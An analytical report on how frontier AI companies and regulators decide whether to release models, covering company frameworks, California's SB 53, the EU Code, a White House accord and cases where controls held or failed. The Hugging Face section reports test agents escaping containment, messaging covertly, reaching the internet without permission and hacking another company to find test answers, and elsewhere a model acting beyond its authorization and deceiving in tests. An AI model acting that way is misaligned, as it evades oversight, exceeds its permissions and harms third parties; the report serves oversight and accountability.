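A larger fine has little effect on people who do not think they are breaking a rule, because they expect no penalty. Dismissing the manager responsible may not help much either, because the successor will face the same deadlines and receive the same information. In 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. Foam had damaged its wing during launch, and NASA had become used to foam strikes, as it had to booster damage before the Challenger disaster. The official investigators concluded that NASA had not fixed the organisational causes of that earlier disaster.

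Penalties can also make matters worse. Vaughan notes that staff may already be cutting corners to save money, and a fine leaves their organisation with less of it. *The Criminalization of Compliance* (2017) argues that compliance programmes modelled on criminal law can lose legitimacy with employees, who then find it easier to excuse breaking a rule while still thinking of themselves as good people. The argument is mainly psychological, but Vaughan cites a review of several studies, which found that a punitive approach by regulators had sometimes reduced compliance. Another study followed white-collar offenders for more than ten years and found no sign that prison had deterred them from offending again.

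Punishment still has some effect, as the Gujarat audits and California's random safety inspections suggest. In both places, outsiders inspected the sites in person, which is close to what Vaughan recommends. She would keep penalties, partly to hold people accountable, but would add frequent visits by regulators, who may notice what insiders have stopped seeing. She accepts that some employees would respond by hiding violations more carefully. She also wants regulators to require top managers to set goals that their staff and budgets can meet, so that lower-level employees have less reason to cut corners.

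## Who can stop a model inside an AI company, and what does the law require?

At the leading American AI developers, executives usually decide whether to release a model, and the people who assess its dangers advise them. Some boards and committees can overrule the executives. California and the European Union require the largest developers to explain how they make these decisions, but neither requires them to get permission before releasing a model, as drug companies must before selling a drug.

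| Company | Who assesses the risk | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names | The board; the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release |
| Anthropic | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | Internal and outside experts | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, most of which a trust can appoint |
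| Google DeepMind | Testing teams | Safety specialists | A company governance body, such as a safety council | Google's management and Alphabet's board |
| Meta | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several disciplines | A leadership team | Mark Zuckerberg and the board |
| xAI | Staff who "own" particular risks | No standing committee named | Management | Elon Musk, who controls the parent company, SpaceX |

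The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are based on frameworks the companies published in 2025, and Anthropic's decision-makers are those named in its 2025 policy. All these companies revise their rules often.

### OpenAI's advisers and its committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with "severe harm", meaning an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development.

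Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that might cross its High threshold for biology, meaning the model could help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. Staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders from different departments. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory experiment. If the model has crossed it, staff report on how someone could use the model to cause the harm and how well the safeguards would prevent this. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate. The chief executive, or someone they have named, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.

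The group therefore cannot stop a release. The chief executive or a delegate appoints its members to one-year terms and chooses its chair. The rules that Caputo examined in 2024 had the chief executive consult the board about these appointments, but the 2025 text no longer mentions this. Management may even decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". This rule sensibly prevents the group from blocking a model without giving a reason by never finishing its review. But a deadline could have prevented that too, without letting management skip the review.

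The group does have some useful powers. It decides whether a model needs a review when this is unclear, so the team that built the model cannot choose to skip one. It can also ask outside experts for an opinion. OpenAI promises to record the group's reasoning, and employees may request a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. An employee who learned from the summary that the group had objected could then raise a concern.

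The framework also lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the first two conditions.

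The Safety and Security Committee has more power than the advisers and belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The Foundation kept 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove every director. California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, agreed not to oppose the change, subject to conditions in a memorandum of 27 October.

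Under the memorandum, the committee can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The committee can therefore block a model because it thinks the thresholds are wrong. Because OpenAI made the agreement with the attorney general, it cannot remove this power just by rewriting a company policy.

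The committee's independence is less certain. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has taken some steps to protect the committee's independence. Its chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings but cannot vote.

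The committee also has to learn of a danger before the release. The Preparedness Framework gives it "visibility into processes" and the right to demand reports, but does not require the chief executive to tell it when management rejects the Safety Advisory Group's advice. A British nuclear operator has to tell its regulator when it rejects comparable advice. The committee could probably fix this itself by demanding a report of every rejected recommendation before the model is released.

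### Anthropic's officer, trust and founders

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives more formal power to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes sure the company designs and carries out the policy properly. In the versions in force during 2025, the chief executive and the officer both had to agree that a model's safeguards were good enough, so either could refuse. The officer also received employees' reports of breaches and had to tell the board promptly about the most dangerous ones.

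In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Other executives would find it hard to ignore a founder. But someone who helps lead the research is less independent of it than an outsider, and probably has a large financial interest in the company's success. The post resembles that of the Qualified Person in the European drug industry, who must personally sign for each batch before its release, except that no public authority can suspend Anthropic's officer for neglecting the job.

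The officer's power also depends on what the policy says. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it dropped a commitment to stop training more capable models, regardless of what competitors did, if its safeguards fell short. It put more emphasis on published risk reports and safety goals. Even an officer who enforces the current policy strictly may have less power to stop a model than under the old one.

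A board with seven seats sits above the officer. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, can appoint and remove four of the directors. Shareholders elect the other three. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, its founders kept 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, as Stokel-Walker reports from the company's prospectus. The founders can therefore choose the three shareholder-elected directors even if every other shareholder disagrees.

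The trust's four directors can outvote the founders' three, but if one of the four changes sides, the founders' directors win. The trustees' choice of directors therefore matters a great deal, and the founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Changing the arrangement would need broad agreement, which protects the trust from new shareholders who might want to abolish it.

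But the trust does not approve models. To stop one, the trustees would have to persuade or replace their directors, who would then have to overrule management. This could take longer than a release does. Frazier also said he had found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required the board to make the final decision on a dangerous model. OpenAI's committee has more direct power because it can halt a release without first changing who runs the company.

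Legal power over executives may also be hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned four days later after employees revolted and investors pressured the board. Anthropic's trustees could face similar pressure, now also from public shareholders.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to requiring a committee's approval. Under its September 2025 version, a model that reaches a critical capability level can go on general release only after a company governance body accepts its safety case, a written argument that the risks are acceptably low. Google has named several such bodies, including the AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and a Responsibility and Safety Council whose members include DeepMind's chief operating officer.

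These councils consist largely of company leaders, so their independence from management is limited. The framework is also unclear about what happens if a council refuses and the chief executive disagrees. The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, is above the councils. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control slightly more than half of the shareholders' votes.

Under Meta's February 2025 framework, research and product teams assess a model and other specialists review their work. A leadership team then approves the release, asks for more tests or requires more safeguards. Meta also promised to stop developing a model if it reached the critical risk level and the company could not reduce the risk. But Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and chairman, and he controls about 60 per cent of the shareholder votes. A board committee could tell him to hold back a model, but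 he could vote its members out at the next election.

xAI's framework of August 2025 assigns named risks to individual employees and lets staff report concerns anonymously, but names no committee that must agree to a release. The company is now part of SpaceX, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note. The board that oversees its models therefore also oversees rockets and satellites, and Musk controls the votes that elect it. At both Meta and xAI, a reviewer who disagrees with the man in charge has nobody inside the company with secure power over him.

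### What California requires

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework.

The framework must explain how the company tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them, and reviews this work when deciding whether to release a model. It must also describe the internal governance that ensures the company does these things. The law does not specify who should decide on a release. A company could probably comply even if its chief executive makes the final decision, as OpenAI's does.

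SB 53 is a form of mandated self-regulation, but a weaker one than the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite propose. No agency has to approve the framework before the company relies on it. Instead, the law tries to make the company's conduct visible:

- When it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.
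- It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
- It must regularly send the office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.

The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The American nuclear rule is broader and protects any employee who raises a safety concern. Large AI developers must have an anonymous reporting channel and update their officers and directors at least every quarter on the reports it receives. That makes it harder for managers to keep an awkward report from the board, though nothing compels the board to act on it.

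Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The law does not let the state block a release. California can therefore punish a company for not following its own framework, but if that framework is weak, the company may be able to release a dangerous model lawfully.

A company can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. A developer could apparently relax a rule, release a model the next day and publish the new rule three weeks later. The report it must publish with the model might reveal the change, but only if an outsider noticed that the report didn't match the published framework. A law could prevent this by requiring notice before a change takes effect, except when the change makes the rules stricter.

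The law may not last either. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress has previously tried to override state AI laws. If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing it, the company frameworks would become voluntary again in the United States.

### What the EU Code adds

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning dangers large enough to affect the public or the market as a whole. Companies can show that they do this by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that refuse must still obey the Act and show in another way that they comply.

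The Code is more specific than SB 53 about how a company should divide responsibility. It separates four jobs:

- Oversight, which normally belongs to a committee of the board or another independent body.
- Ownership, which belongs to the executives who manage the risks and respond to incidents.
- Support and monitoring, by at least one senior executive who is not also responsible for the business activities that may create the risk.
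- Assurance, by someone such as the head of internal audit, who tells the board or another independent body whether the controls are adequate.

This closely follows the Three Lines Model. The condition on the monitoring executive is particularly useful because it stops a company from giving that job to the person responsible for shipping the model. Under the Code, companies should also give these people enough staff, money and access to information, and protect employees who raise concerns. But the Code does not require the board's committee or the auditors to approve each release, so a company could fill all four jobs with capable people and still let the chief executive decide whether to release a model.

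Signatories must send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, which can therefore see more than the public can. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. The Commission can therefore stop a model if the company does not, although it might not act until the model is in use.

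European fines could do much more than California's to deter the company in the earlier example, which gained $60 million by skipping a review. If the company had annual revenue of $20 billion, the largest European fine would be $600 million, and a one-in-ten chance of that fine would cancel the gain on average. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the deterrent is probably smaller.

### OpenAI's second framework

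OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, to comply with SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) says the older Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach. The two frameworks overlap, but they differ in several ways that affect when OpenAI would have to delay a model.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
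|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, from one incident |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control |
| Models covered | Those that might plausibly cross a new capability threshold, including some used only inside OpenAI | Those that meet the legal definitions, mainly once released |
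| At the highest level of capability | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No automatic halt; OpenAI judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Changes to the framework | The Safety Advisory Group recommends, management decides | The legal department runs the process; major changes go to two boards or committees for oversight |

If a model helped a criminal gang carry out a cyberattack that caused $5 billion of damage, the harm would be far below the older framework's threshold for severe harm but well above the new one's. The new framework also covers manipulation, such as interference in elections, which the older one deliberately excludes. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has set no capability levels for it.

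The lower harm threshold may change less than it seems to. For biological and cyber risks, the new framework's second and third tiers use almost the same descriptions as the old High and Critical thresholds. For example, a model still reaches the second biological tier only when it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. OpenAI now counts smaller disasters as harms, but it has not clearly lowered the level of capability that puts a model in a more dangerous tier.

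Perhaps more importantly, the framework that OpenAI has designated for California law has no rule requiring it to halt development of a Critical model. The older framework says that OpenAI will stop developing such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. If OpenAI continued without doing so, it would break its own promise but might not violate SB 53. The attorney general could reply that the new framework describes the two documents as together setting out OpenAI's practices, and refers readers to the older one for details of who decides on releases. No court has ruled on whether continuing would violate SB 53.

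The new framework improves on the old one in some respects. OpenAI must document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and what foreseeable changes would undermine that judgement. It must publish major changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days, and review the whole framework at least once a year. Major changes go to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides its models in the EU. OpenAI says this is "for oversight", but doesn't say that either body has to approve the changes.

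The Irish board also oversees systemic risk for EU purposes, which gives European officials a company in their jurisdiction and directors to question. But a parent company can normally replace a subsidiary's directors, so the Irish board may struggle to hold back a model that the American executives want to release. The public document does not name the executive who monitors systemic risk or the person who provides assurance to the board, though the version for the AI Office may.

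### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia.

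The text commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits", which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.
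3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards and accepted that it might later make sense to turn the four steps into law.

The accord's four layers are a reasonable outline of internal oversight, and they go further than SB 53 by calling for every signatory to have an outside auditor and a board committee. But none of them expressly includes the power to stop a release. A board committee that must make sure problems are fixed could argue that this sometimes requires delaying a model, while the chief executive could argue that the company can fix the problems after release. The accord doesn't resolve that disagreement, whereas OpenAI's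 memorandum with California resolves it in the committee's favour.

The accord has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". A company that lied about keeping its commitments might still be liable under other laws, such as those against deceiving customers or investors. But when Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices.

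Supporters see the accord's lack of detail as an advantage while the technology is changing quickly. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

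The government has since given the accord some structure. In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It met the six companies on 3 December to set deadlines (The News International, 2026, *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock*). The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

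Who chooses the auditors will matter more than the deadline. Under the accord, each company finds its own auditor, who reports to the company's board committee. The auditors in Gujarat reported far more honestly under a system that stopped plants from choosing and paying them and rechecked some of their readings. The task force could ask for similar protections when the companies settle their standards in January. The accord gives the task force no penalty to impose, but it could publicly name a company that missed a deadline, and the government has some influence as a large customer.

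## Have AI companies' internal controls held?

Internal reviewers at AI companies have delayed some models, but people have also bypassed them, and the worst known failure happened during testing, before any release review. Most of the detailed evidence concerns OpenAI. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now controls a competitor, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Current and former insiders testified under oath when the case went to trial in spring 2026.

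Witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution, but they may misremember, and each side calls people who help its case. Companies' own reports contain more detail, but the companies choose what to include. Critics and dismissed employees may be right, but they usually cannot publish the documents that would prove it.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft, one of its major investors, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models. Microsoft said in 2023 that the companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. It said the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

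But Microsoft had already tested an early version of GPT-4 on the public in 2022, before the board reviewed it, through its search engine, Bing, in India. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Rosie Campbell, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, testified about the test. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she thought the company needed to set strong precedents while the stakes were low, so that people would reliably follow the process when models became more powerful.

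*The New Yorker* gave a fuller account, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, the magazine reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. OpenAI board member Natasha McCauley reportedly heard about it only informally. If this account is right, Microsoft bypassed a review that OpenAI's staff respected. A joint review board needs some way to restrain whichever company is in more of a hurry.

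During the test, the chatbot told one user in India that she was "irrelevant and doomed", and another user wrote on a Microsoft forum that the company should remove the bot or fix it completely. The employee who replied did not seem to understand the complaint. Microsoft launched the chatbot publicly in February 2023, and Semafor reported that month that American users met the same belligerence. Nobody was seriously hurt, but a review of the Indian complaints might have caught the fault.

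The board did review another model that might have bypassed it. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had exempted the model. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. She checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, and his account did not match Altman's. She then made sure the model went to the board, according to a summary of her testimony by AI Directory.

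Altman told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. He might have misunderstood what a lawyer had told him. Musk's lawyer went further than Murati, contending that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model with no safety review at all, Piedmont Exedra reports. The lawyer's claim is not evidence, and it conflicts with Murati's account if she meant the same model.

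If Murati is right, the control held because she doubted what Altman, the chief executive, told her and was senior enough to check it with the top lawyer. A junior manager might have taken his word. The board's reviews may not have been very rigorous. According to TechYes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, Helen Toner, a former director who was critical of Altman, testified that the board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

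### Delayed models

Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, gave the best evidence that an internal body can slow a release. He testified in May 2026 that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for more information before its final review had also caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

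This testimony comes from a September report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that calls it encouraging despite criticizing OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional business. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, or how many it let through. The lack of resistance could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays that mattered little to the company. Kolter described postponements, and there is no public example of the committee refusing a release that the chief executive was determined to make.

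The committee probably depends heavily on the staff it oversees. Kolter told the court that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to TechYes (2026). The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had any staff of its own.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (quoted in Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*), meaning it sometimes did things its users had not permitted. Reuters reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, and that the *Wall Street Journal* had also heard of increased deception in tests.

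OpenAI clearly acted on its own test results here, even though doing so was inconvenient. It is less clear whether anyone had to overrule anyone else. If Altman agreed with the testers from the start, the decision resembles Anthropic's six-week pause in November, which its chief executive supported. OpenAI may also have lost little compared with Pfizer, which lost torcetrapib for good, because OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter.

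### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack when working as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Some escaped the closed environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

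OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble about six weeks earlier. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the June decision comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not become clear to the leaders who later needed to know |
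| 27 June | A security alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity had crashed an internal service | The security team fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and hacking tests resumed within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI had not yet linked the attack to its own models |
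| 19–20 July | Another security alert | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected its agents to the attack |

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the attack on its own systems, and had announced it three days before that alert.

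The leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board, although colleagues had seen it in May and June. They therefore treated the crash as a set of technical faults to repair and let the tests restart. Staff at Davis-Besse also had most of the clues, but nobody put them together before the reactor restarted. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

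OpenAI also had one of its best controls switched off during these tests. It has tools that scan a model's written reasoning and alert staff to dangerous plans, and it used them elsewhere, on many training runs and most of its internal coding work. OpenAI later calculated that the tools' current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

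There is no public evidence that the Safety and Security Committee knew about the warnings in May and June. OpenAI said in July that the committee was overseeing the incident review and receiving regular briefings on the new controls, but both came after the attack. Not For Private Gain says it does not know whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. Since even the leaders handling the July crash had not heard of the message board, the committee probably had not either. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a committee that looked only at planned releases might not have come across it.

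OpenAI asked two independent organisations that study the risks of AI, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident, and they published a 91-page report. But OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July (Fortune, 2026). Both missed warnings fell outside those dates, so the public depends on OpenAI's account of who knew about them and why staff did not act on them.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry, called OpenAI's failure to take stronger action "reckless", and complained that the company had redacted many important details from its report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Representative Greg Casar wrote that the company's answers to his questions were insufficient and that it had not released the logs he requested. OpenAI replied to such concerns partly by pointing to its technical report and the outside experts who had checked its findings.

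OpenAI did make expensive changes. It paused some training of its newest models, moved staff to safety and security work, and wrote clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most serious alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This reverses the default on 27 June, when staff needed a reason to stop the test.

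But in August, OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). This may not reduce the amount of work done. When lawyers asked Kolter in May about two safety teams OpenAI had disbanded earlier, he said other teams were continuing some of their research. But Campbell, who belonged to one of the disbanded teams, testified that she left because she saw no opportunity elsewhere in the company to do the work she wanted.

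### Changing the commitments

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell short. The company said that tests could no longer show clearly whether a model was below a dangerous threshold, that governments had not adopted the rules it had hoped its example would encourage, and that one company could not achieve the strictest security on its own. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe.

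The last argument is serious, because a pause by one company protects nobody if a rival soon releases an equally dangerous model. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and the promise was most likely to matter when competition was fierce. Its admission about the tests also suggests that the old rule might soon have delayed a release. If Anthropic could not show that a model was below the threshold, it might have had to treat the model as dangerous and hold it back until the safeguards were ready.

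Anthropic announced and explained the change publicly, so it did not bypass its rules in secret. It also paused its releases in November, even though the old promise was no longer in force. But an employee who thinks the company should stop can no longer point to a rule that requires it to.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not specify any safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI intended to add them before it had such a model, but they were still missing in August 2026, when it concluded that its Astra models might be Critical for hacking.

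OpenAI said it would adopt new safeguards and update the framework, and it kept many Astra training and testing jobs on hold until they met a stricter security standard. The policy seems to have had some effect, because the company accepted delays. But Not For Private Gain reports that by early September OpenAI had formally classed Astra as Critical and still had not updated the framework. The company was therefore deciding how much safety was enough while a valuable model awaited release, which is when its judgement is most likely to suffer.

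### Are the companies' reports accurate?

Anthropic's new policy relies more on published risk reports, so their accuracy matters. METR, which had unusually good access to Anthropic's internal data, reviewed the company's August 2026 report and concluded that it had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

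Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. On 10 November, five days after METR published its estimate, the company said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done.

METR's finding does not show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, and the company deserves some credit for giving a potential critic access to its data. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published assessment, because it thought the evidence could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason, but the removal means that outsiders must rely on METR's judgement, which METR could form only because Anthropic gave it access.

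The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI broke California's AI safety law at least three times in 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, explains that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, commits the company to assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign it one of three tiers for each. OpenAI then published safety documents for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of them mentioned the tiers.

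OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies with the law. It published assessments of these models under its older Preparedness Framework, and says the newer framework explains how its existing practices fit the legal requirements. The Midas Project replies that the older framework does not cover loss of control (the risk that a model escapes human direction), a danger the public had just seen at Hugging Face.

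Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing by reading the documents, which makes this allegation stronger than most. The remaining dispute is about what the law requires OpenAI to publish. The company may have assigned the tiers privately, and a court might accept the older assessments as an adequate summary. The Midas Project made an earlier accusation in February, over the model GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI also disputed. Even if California proved all three violations the group alleges, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

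### The three dismissed researchers

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Wang had helped lead work on safety cases. Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable so that people could monitor it.

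OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the AI safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The researchers dispute this in an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking information to the press or knowingly dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

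Each also gives an individual defence. Korbak says the investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was still developing its rules for it. Balesni says he discussed his work with directors and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and says the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

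Neither side has published enough evidence for an outsider to decide whether the dismissals were justified. A company with valuable secrets may legitimately dismiss people who mishandle them, even if they work on safety. But OpenAI's policies may have been less clear to the people working under them than they looked after the investigation. The letter's main complaint is that OpenAI suddenly dismissed the three for conduct it had treated as normal the month before. The letter contains no claim that they were dismissed for reporting a particular danger.

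The dismissals could discourage other staff even if OpenAI was right. An employee who works with outside evaluators now has to guess which conversations might get them fired, and the safest choice is to say less. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations and to keep Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators access like an employee's.

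OpenAI had tolerated a good deal of open disagreement before this. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, and the researchers say their former employer used to encourage staff to raise concerns. OpenAI may therefore have more to lose than a company where nobody spoke up.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Less is documented about the other large developers. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its safety documentation until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a promise it made at a 2024 international summit in Seoul. Google said it was meeting its public commitments. The delay shows a weakness in reporting, but not whether Google's internal councils reviewed the model properly before release.

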